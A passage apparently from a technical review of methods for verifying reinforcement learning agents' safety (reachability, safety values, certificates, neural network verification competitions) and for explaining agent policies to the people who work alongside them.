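$$s_0 \in \hat{R}_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad T(s,a) \in \hat{R}_{h+1}\ \text{ for every } s \in \hat{R}_h \text{ and every action } a$$

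The first puts the starting state in the first set. The second means that every move from a state in one set leads to a state in the next, so each set must contain everything the agent can reach in that many steps. Suppose the robot starts at A3 and the network adds D1 to the four-step set by mistake. The lists still pass if the five-step set includes D1's neighbours. If the network instead leaves C1 out of the four-step set, the check fails, because B1 is in the three-step set and driving east from there leads to C1.

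This check turns a network's guess into a proof, however accurate the network is on other questions. But it needs the true transition function, and on a small grid it saves little work over a search. It is more useful when a formula can describe a set too large to list.

### Safety values

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds the states from which a system can stay out of danger for good. An engineer first chooses a function $h(s)$ that is negative in failure states and positive or zero elsewhere. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the standard definition of the safety value, where $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, and the equation it satisfies when $f(s,a)$ is the next state:

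$$V(s) = \sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{t \ge 0}\ h(s_t) \qquad\qquad V(s) = \min\big\{\, h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a)) \,\big\}$$

The value $V(s)$ is the lowest safety margin the agent reaches from state $s$ under the best possible policy, where a negative margin means failure. Because this value is a minimum, and not a sum of rewards as in an ordinary value function, no number of deliveries can compensate for a crash. If $V(s)$ is at least 0, some policy can avoid failure forever from $s$.

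Suppose the warehouse robot carries a heavy load and can't stop at once. It is $x$ squares from a worker and moves towards them at $v$ squares per step. After each step, it can reduce its speed by one. It fails if it reaches the worker, so let $h = x - 1$, which is negative when $x$ is 0. From a speed of 3, the robot needs at least 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares to stop. At a distance of 7, it can stop one square short, so $V$ is 0. At a distance of 6, $h$ is 5, which is still positive, but the robot can't avoid a collision, so $V$ is −1.

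Engineers can use these values in a safety filter. The robot follows its normal policy as long as the next state has a value of at least 0, and otherwise takes the action with the highest safety value. If the values are exact and the robot starts in a safe state, it never enters an unsafe one.

Computing exact values is difficult in systems with many variables. The usual numerical method puts a grid over the state space, and 100 points for each of six variables already make a trillion grid points. Reinforcement learning can train a network on sampled states instead, but the equation above is a poor training target because it has more than one solution. If $V$ were −100 everywhere, the equation would hold in the robot example. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) credits Fisac and colleagues with solving this in 2019 by adding a discount factor, which leaves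 only one solution:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\, h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a)) \,\big\}$$

However, heavy discounting can make an unsafe state appear safe. At a distance of 6 and a speed of 3, where a collision is inevitable, the new equation gives −0.90 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and −0.05 with $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0.8$ it gives +0.81, so the filter would treat the state as safe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives a training rule that avoids this problem. The rule's only solution exactly matches a Hamilton-Jacobi value function, and in numerical tests the boundary between positive and negative values agreed with the one from conventional methods.

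A correct training rule removes one source of error, but a network trained on samples still only approximates the solution. Near the boundary of the safe set, a small error in the wrong direction is enough for the filter to allow an action that leads to a crash. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) shows that a policy restricted to the right actions never leaves the safe set, but notes that its learned version only approximates this restriction and does not guarantee safety by itself. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) also approximates the safe set, using recorded data from road vehicles, because the exact solution scales badly. A learned safety value can therefore make an agent safer, but proving it safe requires checking the function that training produced.

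### Certificates

A certificate is a function whose checkable properties prove that a system is safe or reaches its goal. An engineer can guess the function or a network can learn it, and the proof holds either way as long as the check is sound.

A barrier function is a certificate for safety. In a deterministic system with a fixed policy, a function $B$ proves safety if it meets three conditions:

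- $B(s) \le 0$ in every starting state.
- $B(s) > 0$ in every failure state.
- Whenever $B(s) \le 0$, the policy's next state also has $B \le 0$.

The system starts on the side where $B$ is at most 0 and can't cross to the other. For the loaded robot, consider the policy that always brakes, and let

$$B(x,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(v+1) + 1 - x$$

The first term is the stopping distance. If the robot starts at least 7 squares away at a speed of 3, $B$ is at most 0. If it has reached the worker, $x$ is 0 and $B$ is at least 1. After one step of braking, the distance is $x - v$ and the speed is $v - 1$, so $B$ becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(v-1)v + 1 - x + v$, which simplifies to the old value. Once the robot has stopped, $B$ stays the same. All three conditions therefore hold for every distance and speed, which no number of test drives could prove. In this example $B$ also equals $-V$, so a network that learned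 the safety value perfectly would have learned a certificate.

When actions have uncertain results, researchers use supermartingales, functions whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. To prove that a system reaches its goal, they find a non-negative function whose expected value falls by at least some fixed amount $\varepsilon$ at every step before the goal. The expected value can't fall by $\varepsilon$ forever without becoming negative, so the system reaches the goal with probability 1.

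Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that an ordinary value function can supply such a function. For arrival at a goal where the agent then stays, the reward is 1 for every step in the goal and 0 elsewhere. The certificate is the gap between the highest possible value and the actual one:

$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose the robot, without its load, follows the shortest route from A3 to the dock and stays there. As in the earlier examples with slipping wheels, each move succeeds with probability 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible value is 10.

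| Moves to the dock | $W$ now | Expected $W$ after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.42 | 4.91 |
| 3 | 3.23 | 2.48 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected drop is at least 0.5 on every square of the route, so $W$ certifies that this policy reaches the dock with probability 1. The theorem requires a set of states that the policy never leaves and an upper limit on the expected arrival time. It also covers more complicated requirements, including any that linear temporal logic can express, such as visiting two places repeatedly while avoiding a third.

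Abate and colleagues tested the method on a slippery 20-by-20 grid, where a move goes in the intended direction two times in three and sideways otherwise. For each of eight requirements, they chose one policy that satisfies it with certainty and one that doesn't. Every satisfying policy yielded a valid certificate, and every other policy failed the check, including one that would have succeeded 83% of the time. An independent model-checking program confirmed the results.

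However, they calculated the values exactly from known transition probabilities and left learned values to future work. Learned values may not pass the check easily. If the robot never slips and $\gamma$ is 0.9, $W$ ranges from 0 to 10, but at a distance of 50 moves it falls by only 0.006 per move. An error of 0.01 between two neighbouring squares would break the certificate. This failure is at least safe, because the checker rejects the function instead of approving a dangerous policy.

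A reach-avoid certificate is a non-negative function that proves a system will probably reach its goal without first entering a dangerous state. Its value is at most 1 in every starting state and at least $\beta$ in every dangerous one, and its expected value falls until the system reaches the goal. A non-negative quantity that never rises on average has at most a $1/\beta$ chance of ever growing from 1 to $\beta$, so the system succeeds with probability at least $1 - 1/\beta$, which is 99% when $\beta = 100$. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses this bound.

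Engineers seldom have a formula as convenient as the one for stopping distance. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the leading alternative, a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a network to meet the conditions on a sample of states, and the verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space. If the verifier finds a state where they fail, that counterexample goes into the training data and the learner trains the network again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

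The search for a certificate may also never end, leaving it unclear whether the policy is unsafe or the learner just failed to find a certificate. *Training with Hard Constraints* makes a certificate easier to find by training it together with the policy, so that the policy can change when it is hard to certify. *VeRecycle* reuses probabilistic guarantees from an old certificate when the system changes after a successful proof, which would help with an agent that keeps learning or moves to a different floor.

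### Guarantees from samples

Statistical methods test randomly chosen states instead of checking every one. They work even when the system is a black box, but they allow a stated rate of failure.

Conformal prediction turns a network's uncertain answers into sets that contain the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers know which squares are reachable on each of 99 warehouse maps. For each map, they record the lowest probability that the network gave to any reachable square. They use the fifth lowest of these 99 numbers as the threshold. On a new map, they list every square whose probability is at least the threshold. If the new map comes from the same source as the others, the lowest probability among its reachable squares is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it lands below the threshold at most 5 times in 100. The list therefore contains every reachable square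 on at least 95% of maps.

Conformal prediction directly fixes the missing squares and needs no assumptions about how the network works. A bad network just produces long lists. However, the engineers need correct answers for the 99 maps. The 95% is also an average over maps, so the method could fail on nearly every map with a staircase if such maps are rare. Unlike temperature scaling, it gives a guarantee, but the guarantee no longer holds when conditions change.

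Scenario methods sample whole runs instead. If an agent fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ independent runs is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. After 299 runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million runs without a failure. They need even more if they used the same runs to tune the policy or fit a safe set, because the runs are then no longer an independent test.

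Both methods can miss failures that occupy a tiny part of the space. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest in which programs try to prove or refute requirements on neural networks. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches near the worst ones. Its developer labels its answers that a requirement holds "high-confidence but unsound". On a set of 1,080 requirements for small text classifiers, the winning program proved 433 and found counterexamples to the other 647. SobolBox marked 816 as holding. The organisers counted 403 of these answers as wrong when they allowed for tiny rounding errors in the counterexamples.

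Another entrant, NNV, reported that 190 of 200 requirements on image classifiers held, but 19 of these answers were wrong by the same count. The results probably come from NNV's conformal prediction mode, since the winner could prove only 100. A probabilistic guarantee of this kind may be correct about random inputs and still give no protection against an input that someone has searched for. An agent also searches, since training may lead it straight to an unusual state if that state brings more reward. A guarantee that engineers obtained under the old policy is therefore little evidence about the new one.

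### Proving things about a network

The best-known test case for verifying networks is a version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers calculated a large table scoring each possible advisory in each situation, then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less memory. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its direction, and outputs five scores, one for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The networks therefore store answers to queries about the values of actions, much as a Q-function does.

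Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). They wrote ten properties, each specifying a range for every input and a condition on the costs. One requires that when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" never has the lowest cost. A range contains infinitely many situations, so testing can find a violation but can't rule one out.

Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which output the larger of 0 and their input. Fixing which of the two each unit outputs reduces the whole network to simple linear formulas. But 300 units allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the network.

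Verifiers work with ranges of values. Consider a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two units that compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and an output that adds them. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so adding their ranges puts the output between 0 and 2, which is too loose. The verifier therefore splits the input range at 0. In each half, one unit is always 0 and the other is at most 1, so the output is at most 1, which proves the claim. The leading verifiers use tighter bounds and split many times, but the principle is the same.

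Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has progressed rapidly. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 cases. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. In the 2025 competition, three programs settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per case, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

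The table shows the best result on several other sets of problems from the same competition.

| Network | Parameters | Cases | Settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
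| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is large, but its requirements concern only small changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel. The safety certificates have at most a few thousand parameters and describe systems with only two to six variables, but their conditions must hold across the entire state space. The transformers were hard to verify even though the proposers had made them unusually shallow and narrow. A QDIN-style network that takes in a whole map would be difficult to verify because it would have many inputs, contain attention, and need to be checked for every possible map.

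The verification programs can also be wrong. One set of 50 problems contained only false requirements, with counterexamples that the designers had hidden well. NeuralSAT, the runner-up in the competition, wrongly reported 12 of them as proved, and another program, CORA, wrongly reported 18. The winner found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had designed the problems. Some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding. The organisers want programs to eventually output proofs that other software can check.

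### Does a readable policy take less time to verify?

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, provide some evidence that more interpretable policies are also faster to verify. They trained small networks, decision trees and linear formulas to imitate expert agents, then wrote each policy as a plain program. They used the time the program took to choose an action and its size in bytes as stand-ins for interpretability.

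They also measured verification time for the networks, using 500 random queries per environment about whether the policy ever takes an action in a given range when the state is in another given range. For a lunar lander, an example would be whether the policy ever pushes downwards close to the ground. They reported times only for queries where the answer was no, since those answers prove safety. Verification time rose steeply as networks became larger and slower, in line with a theoretical argument that it grows exponentially with size.

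The result is less informative about people because all three measures are of computing resources, and a larger network unsurprisingly uses more of each. The queries were random and did not represent known hazards, and the comparison left out decision trees because they need different verification software. The study gives a good reason to keep a network small if someone has to verify it, but it does not test whether dividing a large network into query heads would have the same benefit.

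### From the network to the world

The ACAS Xu proofs are about a network's outputs and don't show that two aircraft will stay apart. To prove that they will, a verifier has to connect the network to a model of how the aircraft move, feed each new state back into the network, and compute bounds that contain every state the aircraft could reach over time.

Sasaki and colleagues report on a 2026 competition for such closed-loop systems. One benchmark, VerticalCAS, uses nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. In the scenario, the pilot's aircraft is descending and another aircraft is about 130 feet below it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. Each advisory leaves the pilot a choice of accelerations, so the model must include an assumption about which one the pilot chooses. The table shows CORA's results.

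| Initial descent | Pilot takes the middle acceleration | Pilot takes the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 feet per second | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 feet per second | Violation found | Violation found |

At 22.5 feet per second, both columns use the same networks and physics and differ only in the assumed pilot behavior. A reader who sees "proved safe" without knowing this assumption could be badly misled. The full requirement covers every choice the pilot could make, but even the worst-case column follows only one at each step.

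Closed-loop proofs also become less precise with each step, because the verifier encloses the possible states in a slightly larger set with a simple shape and starts the next step from that set. In a benchmark where a controller trained by reinforcement learning steers a spacecraft for 40 seconds, simulations looked stable, but the verifier CORA could not reach a verdict because its set grew too large. In another benchmark, CORA could prove that a controller balances a pole on a cart only after CORA's developers shrank every range of starting states to 40% of its size, which leaves about 2.6% of the original four-dimensional set.

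A verdict of "unknown" comes from a sound but incomplete verifier, which never approves an unsafe system but may fail to approve a safe one. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) explains that researchers often use such verifiers because exact ones take too much computation. Training can make a controller easier to verify. The competition included two controllers of the same size for a robot that drives around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of uncertain states instead of single points. Designers who want verifiable answers from an agent should therefore plan for verification before they train it.

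### Who checks the model?

Any proof that a system is safe in the world relies on a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds on this with a general programme, which proposes that a safe AI system should come with three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. People then have to trust these three components, but not the system's network, however large it is.

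One objection is that the world model is the hard part. A floor plan is easy to write down, but a model of how workers move around a robot is much harder, and a model of how a society reacts to an AI system's advice may be impossible to get right. If the model leaves out wet floors, the robot can crash despite a valid proof. In one of the 2025 competition's benchmarks, programs try to prove that a controller stabilises a drone, but the drone's dynamics come from a small network trained to approximate them. The winning program proved 68 requirements and refuted 12. The proofs apply to the approximation, and they carry over to a real drone only if someone can show how far the two differ. A model recovered from an agent's choices doesn't solve this either, since certifying its transitions requires the true probabilities.

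Defenders of the approach can reply that a model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that might happen, just as an over-approximation may contain extra squares. Rather than predict a worker's path, the model can let the worker move in any direction at up to a certain speed. A proof then covers every worker who stays within that limit. But fewer systems pass when the model allows more behavior. VerticalCAS, for example, passed at 22.5 feet per second only with a well-behaved pilot. A cautious enough model of people may rule out any robot that moves.

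Engineers can also have the system check its observations against the model as it runs, and switch to a simple backup controller when an observation falls outside what the model allows. This catches many modelling errors, but only after an observation has contradicted the model, so the backup needs a guarantee that holds in conditions the model failed to predict. For the loaded robot, braking is a good backup on a dry floor, but on a wet floor the stopping distance is longer than the certificate states, and by the time the robot detects that it is sliding, it may be too close to the worker to stop.

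These replies are most convincing for systems with simple physics and a restricted space, such as a robot in a fenced area with a regularly inspected floor, where engineers can measure stopping distances, add a margin and keep people out. The replies are least convincing where safety depends on how people might react, because engineers can't model those reactions exactly, and a cautious model rules out almost everything useful.

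## People asking questions of agents

People who work near a robot want to ask "When do you turn south?" or "Why didn't you take the short way?" and get an answer in words they use themselves; they rarely need a certificate. A program has to translate the question into a query it can compute, then translate the result, which may be a list of states or a difference between two values, back into ordinary words. If either translation is wrong, a person can misunderstand the agent even though the agent's own numbers are right.

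### Describing a policy in a worker's words

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents algorithms that let a robot describe its policy and answer general and targeted questions from the people it works with. The algorithms apply to controllers that engineers wrote as conditional rules, reinforcement learning agents that keep their values in a table, and agents that use deep networks.

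The answer to a question such as "When do you drive south?" is a summary. Suppose the warehouse robot follows the shortest route from A3 to the loading dock at C3. A program can run the policy and sort the squares on the route by whether the robot drives south there. It does at C1 and C2, but not at A3, A2, A1 or B1. If the worker's vocabulary consists of the columns and rows of the floor plan, the program can look for the shortest description that fits C1 and C2 but none of the other four squares. "In row 1" fails because it also fits A1 and B1. "In column C" works, so the answer is "I drive south when I'm in column C."

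The vocabulary limits how accurate the answer can be. If the worker had words for rows but not for columns, no description would separate C1 from A1 and B1, so the program's answer would sometimes be wrong. The answer also covers only the squares that the program looked at, so it may not hold in column D. It describes what the robot does, but not why.

A plain description of behaviour can expose a fault. If a robot's answer were "I drive south when I'm in column C or when my left sensor is off", a worker who has never programmed one could see that something was wrong. Hayes and Shah report that their descriptions help non-experts diagnose faults.

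### Answering "why not?"

People often ask for an explanation because they expected the agent to do something else. Sreedharan and Kambhampati's *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable* gives an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player's character, Panama Joe, has to fetch a key, and the agent's plan makes him jump over a skull on the way. Someone who doesn't know the rules might ask why he doesn't walk through it. The agent may work with pixels and have no concept of a skull. It could replay the game with Joe walking into the skull and highlight the pixels that mattered, but the person would still have to work out what the highlighting means.

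Sreedharan and Kambhampati propose translating part of the agent's model into PDDL, a standard planning language that describes each action by its effects and the preconditions that must hold before it. The person supplies the vocabulary by labelling examples, such as screens where Joe is or isn't next to the skull, and a classifier learns each term from them. The program then tries actions in many states of the agent's model and looks for a precondition that the person's alternative plan violates. In this case, Joe can move left only if he is away from the skull or has a sword.

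The program can answer one question without recovering all the rules, by considering only states within a few steps of the plan. Joe can't get a sword on the first screen, so an answer that covers only that screen can be shortened to "not next to the skull". The shorter answer is easier to read, but it will mislead anyone who applies it to a later screen.

The vocabulary may also lack a word needed for the answer. Suppose a worker asks why the robot didn't drive south from C1, and the available terms are the columns, the rows and whether the robot is carrying a load. If the robot's model contains two states that match on all these terms, but driving south works in one and fails in the other, no precondition in those terms can explain the difference. The program should then request a new term, such as "someone is working at C2", instead of giving the closest answer it can find. Sreedharan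 and Kambhampati see this as an advantage of letting the agent keep its own model and using the person's words only for explanation. How to prompt people for the right term is an open problem.

The program's answer can be wrong if a classifier mislabels a screen or if the program misses the one state that would have ruled the answer out, so Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that it estimate its confidence and show it to the user. They also warn that an agent may not use its own model correctly when it decides. Walking into the skull would kill Joe, but the agent may have jumped only because jumping happened to bring reward in training. The answer would then be correct about the game but wrong about why the agent jumped.

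### Values made from readable predictions

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, deal with this problem by making the agent choose its actions on the basis of the same predictions that explain them. Engineers first pick features that people understand, such as engine use or a safe landing. For each feature, the agent learns a general value function, which predicts how much of that feature will accumulate if the agent takes a given action and then follows its own policy. A second network, the combining function $\hat{C}$, turns the list of predictions $\hat{Q}_F$ into a value for the action:

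$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{C}\big(\hat{Q}_F(s,a)\big)$$

The agent takes the action with the highest value, so the state can affect its choice only through the predictions.

This design is circular, because the policy depends on the predictions and the predictions are about the policy. Lin and colleagues prove that a simplified version, which uses tables instead of networks, still converges to the best policy if the features are expressive enough and the learning targets stay fixed for long enough between updates. In their training method, errors in the value change only the combining function, while the predictions learn only from the features that the agent goes on to experience. If errors in the value also changed the predictions, training could turn a number labelled "engine use" into something else that was more useful for predicting reward.

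In the floor plan, the robot is at C1, on its way to the dock, and people are working at C2. The route south takes two moves and goes through C2. The route east takes four moves, going around through column D, and the robot picks up one unit of charge at the charging point at D1. The robot drives east, and a worker asks why it didn't go south. Suppose the combining function multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds the results.

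| Prediction | East | South | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied squares entered | 0 | 1 | −1 | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Units of charge gained | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Moves to the dock | 4 | 2 | +2 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Turns | 2 | 1 | +1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The contributions add up to 1.2, which is exactly how much higher the value of driving east is. Lin and colleagues call an explanation with this property "sound".

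A table like this would overwhelm people if it had many rows, and one of the agents Lin and colleagues trained uses 131 features. The researchers therefore look for the smallest set of reasons in favour that outweighs all the reasons against. Here the reasons against total 2.3 and the occupied square alone contributes 3.0, so the short answer is "because people are working at C2".

If the combining function is a network, its features have no fixed weights, so Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients. This method moves gradually from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one and averages the effect of each feature along the way. For example, if the penalty were 3 times the square of the number of occupied squares, the value's slope would be −6 at one square and 0 at none. The average is −3, so the contribution is again 3.0. The contributions always add up to the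 difference in value, but when features interact, other ways of dividing the difference would also add up to it.

The researchers trained their agents ten times in each of three environments. In Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the agents eventually performed as well as standard ones. The third, Tug of War, is a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that produce troops to attack each other's bases along two lanes. The new agents did as well as the standard ones or better in this game, and the version with 17 features won nearly all its games. Readable predictions did not reduce performance in these environments, though engineers had to supply suitable features.

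Some of the explanations exposed faults. In Cart Pole, when the cart was near the right end of its track, the agent pushed it left, mainly because of the cart's position. The researchers then mirrored the state, which put the cart near the left end. The agent should have pushed right but pushed left again, and the explanation depended mostly on the pole's angle. The agent had not learned how dangerous the left end was.

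In a game of Tug of War that the agent lost, it bought only one building in the bottom lane while a large enemy force was attacking there. It had correctly predicted that buying more would protect the bottom base, but the damage it expected to do in the top lane outweighed that benefit. Someone who asked only about the bottom lane would have gotten a correct answer and missed the fault. The agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training.

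Lin and colleagues chose these examples, so the examples don't show how often a user would notice a fault. A sound explanation can also contain a false prediction. If the robot wrongly predicts that it will meet nobody at C2, its explanation will accurately describe a preference based on that mistake. Users could also mistake a near tie for a firm judgement if they saw the reasons for a preference without its size. In one Lunar Lander state, the agent slightly preferred the main engine to the right engine, and the explanation gave distance and the right landing leg as reasons.

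### Interrogating an agent from outside

Embedded self-predictions require engineers to build a new agent. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, instead developed a program that questions an existing agent without access to its internals. Each question gives a starting state and a plan. The answer is the number of steps the agent completed and the state it ended in. The program uses these answers to work out the preconditions and effects of each action in terms the user has chosen.

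Two actions and five facts already allow $7^{10}$, or about 280 million, possible descriptions. The program narrows them down by considering one fact at a time. For example, picking up a box might require an empty gripper, require a full one, or not depend on the gripper. The program takes two of these candidates and uses planning software to find a question for which they imply different answers. If the robot picks up a box with an empty gripper, the candidate that requires a full gripper must be wrong. When the program discards a candidate, it also discards every longer description that includes it, so each answer can eliminate many possibilities.

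The researchers tested the program on ten standard planning problems and on two simulated games in which the agent reported its state as a picture. The table shows a selection. "Items to settle" is the number of places where a fact could appear in an action's preconditions or effects.

| Problem | Facts | Actions | Items to settle | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
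| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |
| Sokoban (pictures) | 35 | 3 | 210 | 201 |
| Doors (pictures) | 10 | 2 | 40 | 252 |

The program recovered correct descriptions, usually with far fewer queries than there were items to settle. Doors was an exception, needing more than six queries per item. The picture tests also relied on classifiers that the researchers had written for each fact. For comparison, they ran FAMA, which learns from recorded behaviour, on random recordings. FAMA sometimes came close to the right description sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling, so a user would not have known when to stop.

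In these tests the program supplied the plan and a simulator or hidden model determined what happened, so the agent made no decisions of its own. The descriptions therefore cover what the actions do, and they would repeat any mistake in a simulator. Verma and colleagues note that if an agent has a reliable model of its own, the program could ask the agent what it expects to happen, and the description would then reflect the agent's self-assessment.

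In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma and colleagues ask about the agent's ability instead. Their program gives the agent a starting state and a target state, and the agent tries to get from one to the other by its own methods. In the Zelda game, for example, the program tests whether the monster Ganon must be alive for the agent to defeat him. It chooses a starting state where Ganon is present and a target state that is the same except that he is gone. The agent succeeds, so the program rejects the candidate description that requires Ganon to be dead already.

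The researchers tested this approach in four games, using agents that either followed hand-written policies or searched for a route. None had learned its policy by reinforcement learning. The mathematical guarantees also assume that the agent can move between any two states that look the same in the user's vocabulary. This assumption could easily fail in a warehouse. If the vocabulary has no term for battery charge, a robot at the dock with an empty battery looks the same as one with a full battery, but it may have no way to recharge.

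*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) extends interrogation to actions with uncertain results. Each query contains a policy instead of a fixed plan. In one example, the policy tells a robot to pick up an item if there is one on the table, carry it to the dishwasher and put it in. The robot tries this several times, and each attempt ends when it meets a goal or runs out of steps. The program works out which results each action can have, then counts how often each occurred. If the robot gripped a can successfully in 8 of 10 recorded attempts, the estimated probability of success is 0.8.

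The researchers tested the program on five simulated agents, including a café robot and a warehouse robot. The program learned from one small problem with at most seven objects. When the researchers compared what it learned with the agents' true behaviour on larger problems, the difference was close to zero for all five. These agents were planning systems too, so the test shows that the method can describe an agent that plans with clear rules, but not that it can describe the irregular abilities of a trained network.

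Each query used five attempts, and the program counted the goal as reached if at least one succeeded. This is a reasonable test of what is possible, but a worker who hears "the robot can load the dishwasher" probably expects it to succeed most of the time. Five attempts also have a 77% chance of missing a result that occurs in 5% of attempts. The program reduces this risk by pooling the attempts from all its queries.

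### Testing the predictions inside a search

Some agents choose each move by predicting where many possible moves would lead. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues let testers check these predictions directly. Their agent also plays Tug of War. Before each move, it builds a tree of both players' possible moves over the next two rounds. One learned component predicts the next state, another estimates the probability of winning, and a third selects the moves to consider. Because the search procedure is sound, testers can look for errors in the learned components without following how the agent combines thousands of predictions into a decision.

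The testers write rules that the predictions should never break, and a database returns every prediction that breaks one. Some rules concern a single state, such as "there can be no troops without a building to produce them". Others compare a state with the one before it, such as "a base can't regain health". A third kind tests symmetry by swapping the two lanes or the two players and checking that the predictions swap too.

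The developers first tried this on one game the agent had lost, although it won 80% to 90% of its games overall. The game produced 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the enemy's top base regained more than 5 points of health. The same check on the agent's own top base found 2,403 violations. In 663 cases, the agent also predicted Immortals, a type of troop, without any building to produce them. The developers think the agent rarely bought Immortals and so had little experience with them.

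These numbers show that an agent can win most of its games with a model that breaks basic rules, but they don't measure how much the errors matter. A predicted gain of 6 points counts as a violation, but a base starts with 2,000 points, so an error that small may never change a decision. To find out which violations contributed to the defeat, someone would have to correct the predictions and see whether the agent chose different moves.

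Lam and colleagues then recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules. They produced 126 rules. The researchers judged that 98 were logically correct and that 12 described suspicious but possible situations. About two-thirds of these 110 rules were not adapted from the examples provided, and some covered faults the researchers had not thought of. One rule revealed that the agent predicted some chance of winning in a lane where its base had already fallen.

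The other 16 rules were wrong. A tester who misunderstands the game can report a fault that the agent does not have, so someone else needs to check the rules as well as the violations. The method also requires predictions that people can read, so it does not work with MuZero's hidden states.

### Do people do better with the answers?

An answer might help someone predict what an agent will do, find its faults, decide when to rely on it, or get more work done with it. An answer that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

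The best evidence on prediction here is a controlled study in the capabilities paper by Verma and colleagues. They divided 108 people into two equal groups. One group received descriptions of the agent's capabilities, such as defeating the monster, and the other received its basic actions, such as keystrokes. Verma and colleagues report that the first group predicted the agent better. This supports their claim that people reason more easily about capabilities than about keystrokes, but a list of keystrokes is a weak comparison. The study does not show whether the descriptions would help people more than watching the agent play for the same amount of time.

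The study by Lam and colleagues shows that trained students can write useful tests for finding faults. But it had no comparison group, so it can't show that students find more faults with the tool than by watching replays. It also measured how many rules the students wrote, not whether developers could use the results to improve the agent.

Neither study measured whether people relied on an agent appropriately, which is different from whether they trusted it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a robot answers 100 questions about its routes and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a worker accepts 60 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and checks the other 35. With explanations, the worker accepts 78 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, and checks only 4. A questionnaire would probably show that the worker trusts the robot more with explanations. The worker also makes 31 fewer checks, but acts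 on 13 more wrong answers. If a check takes a minute and a mistake wastes an hour, the explanations save 31 minutes and waste 13 hours.

A good study of reliance would measure how often people accept an agent's correct answers separately from how often they accept its wrong ones. It would also need a group that receives plausible but false explanations of the same length as the real ones. If people in that group accept as many answers as people given the real explanations, the real explanations are persuading people without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

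Measuring whether people achieve more requires another test, such as counting deliveries per hour. Someone may understand a robot better and still work more slowly because reading explanations takes time. People can also benefit from knowing about only one or two faults that affect their work, even if they still predict the robot's behavior poorly in general.

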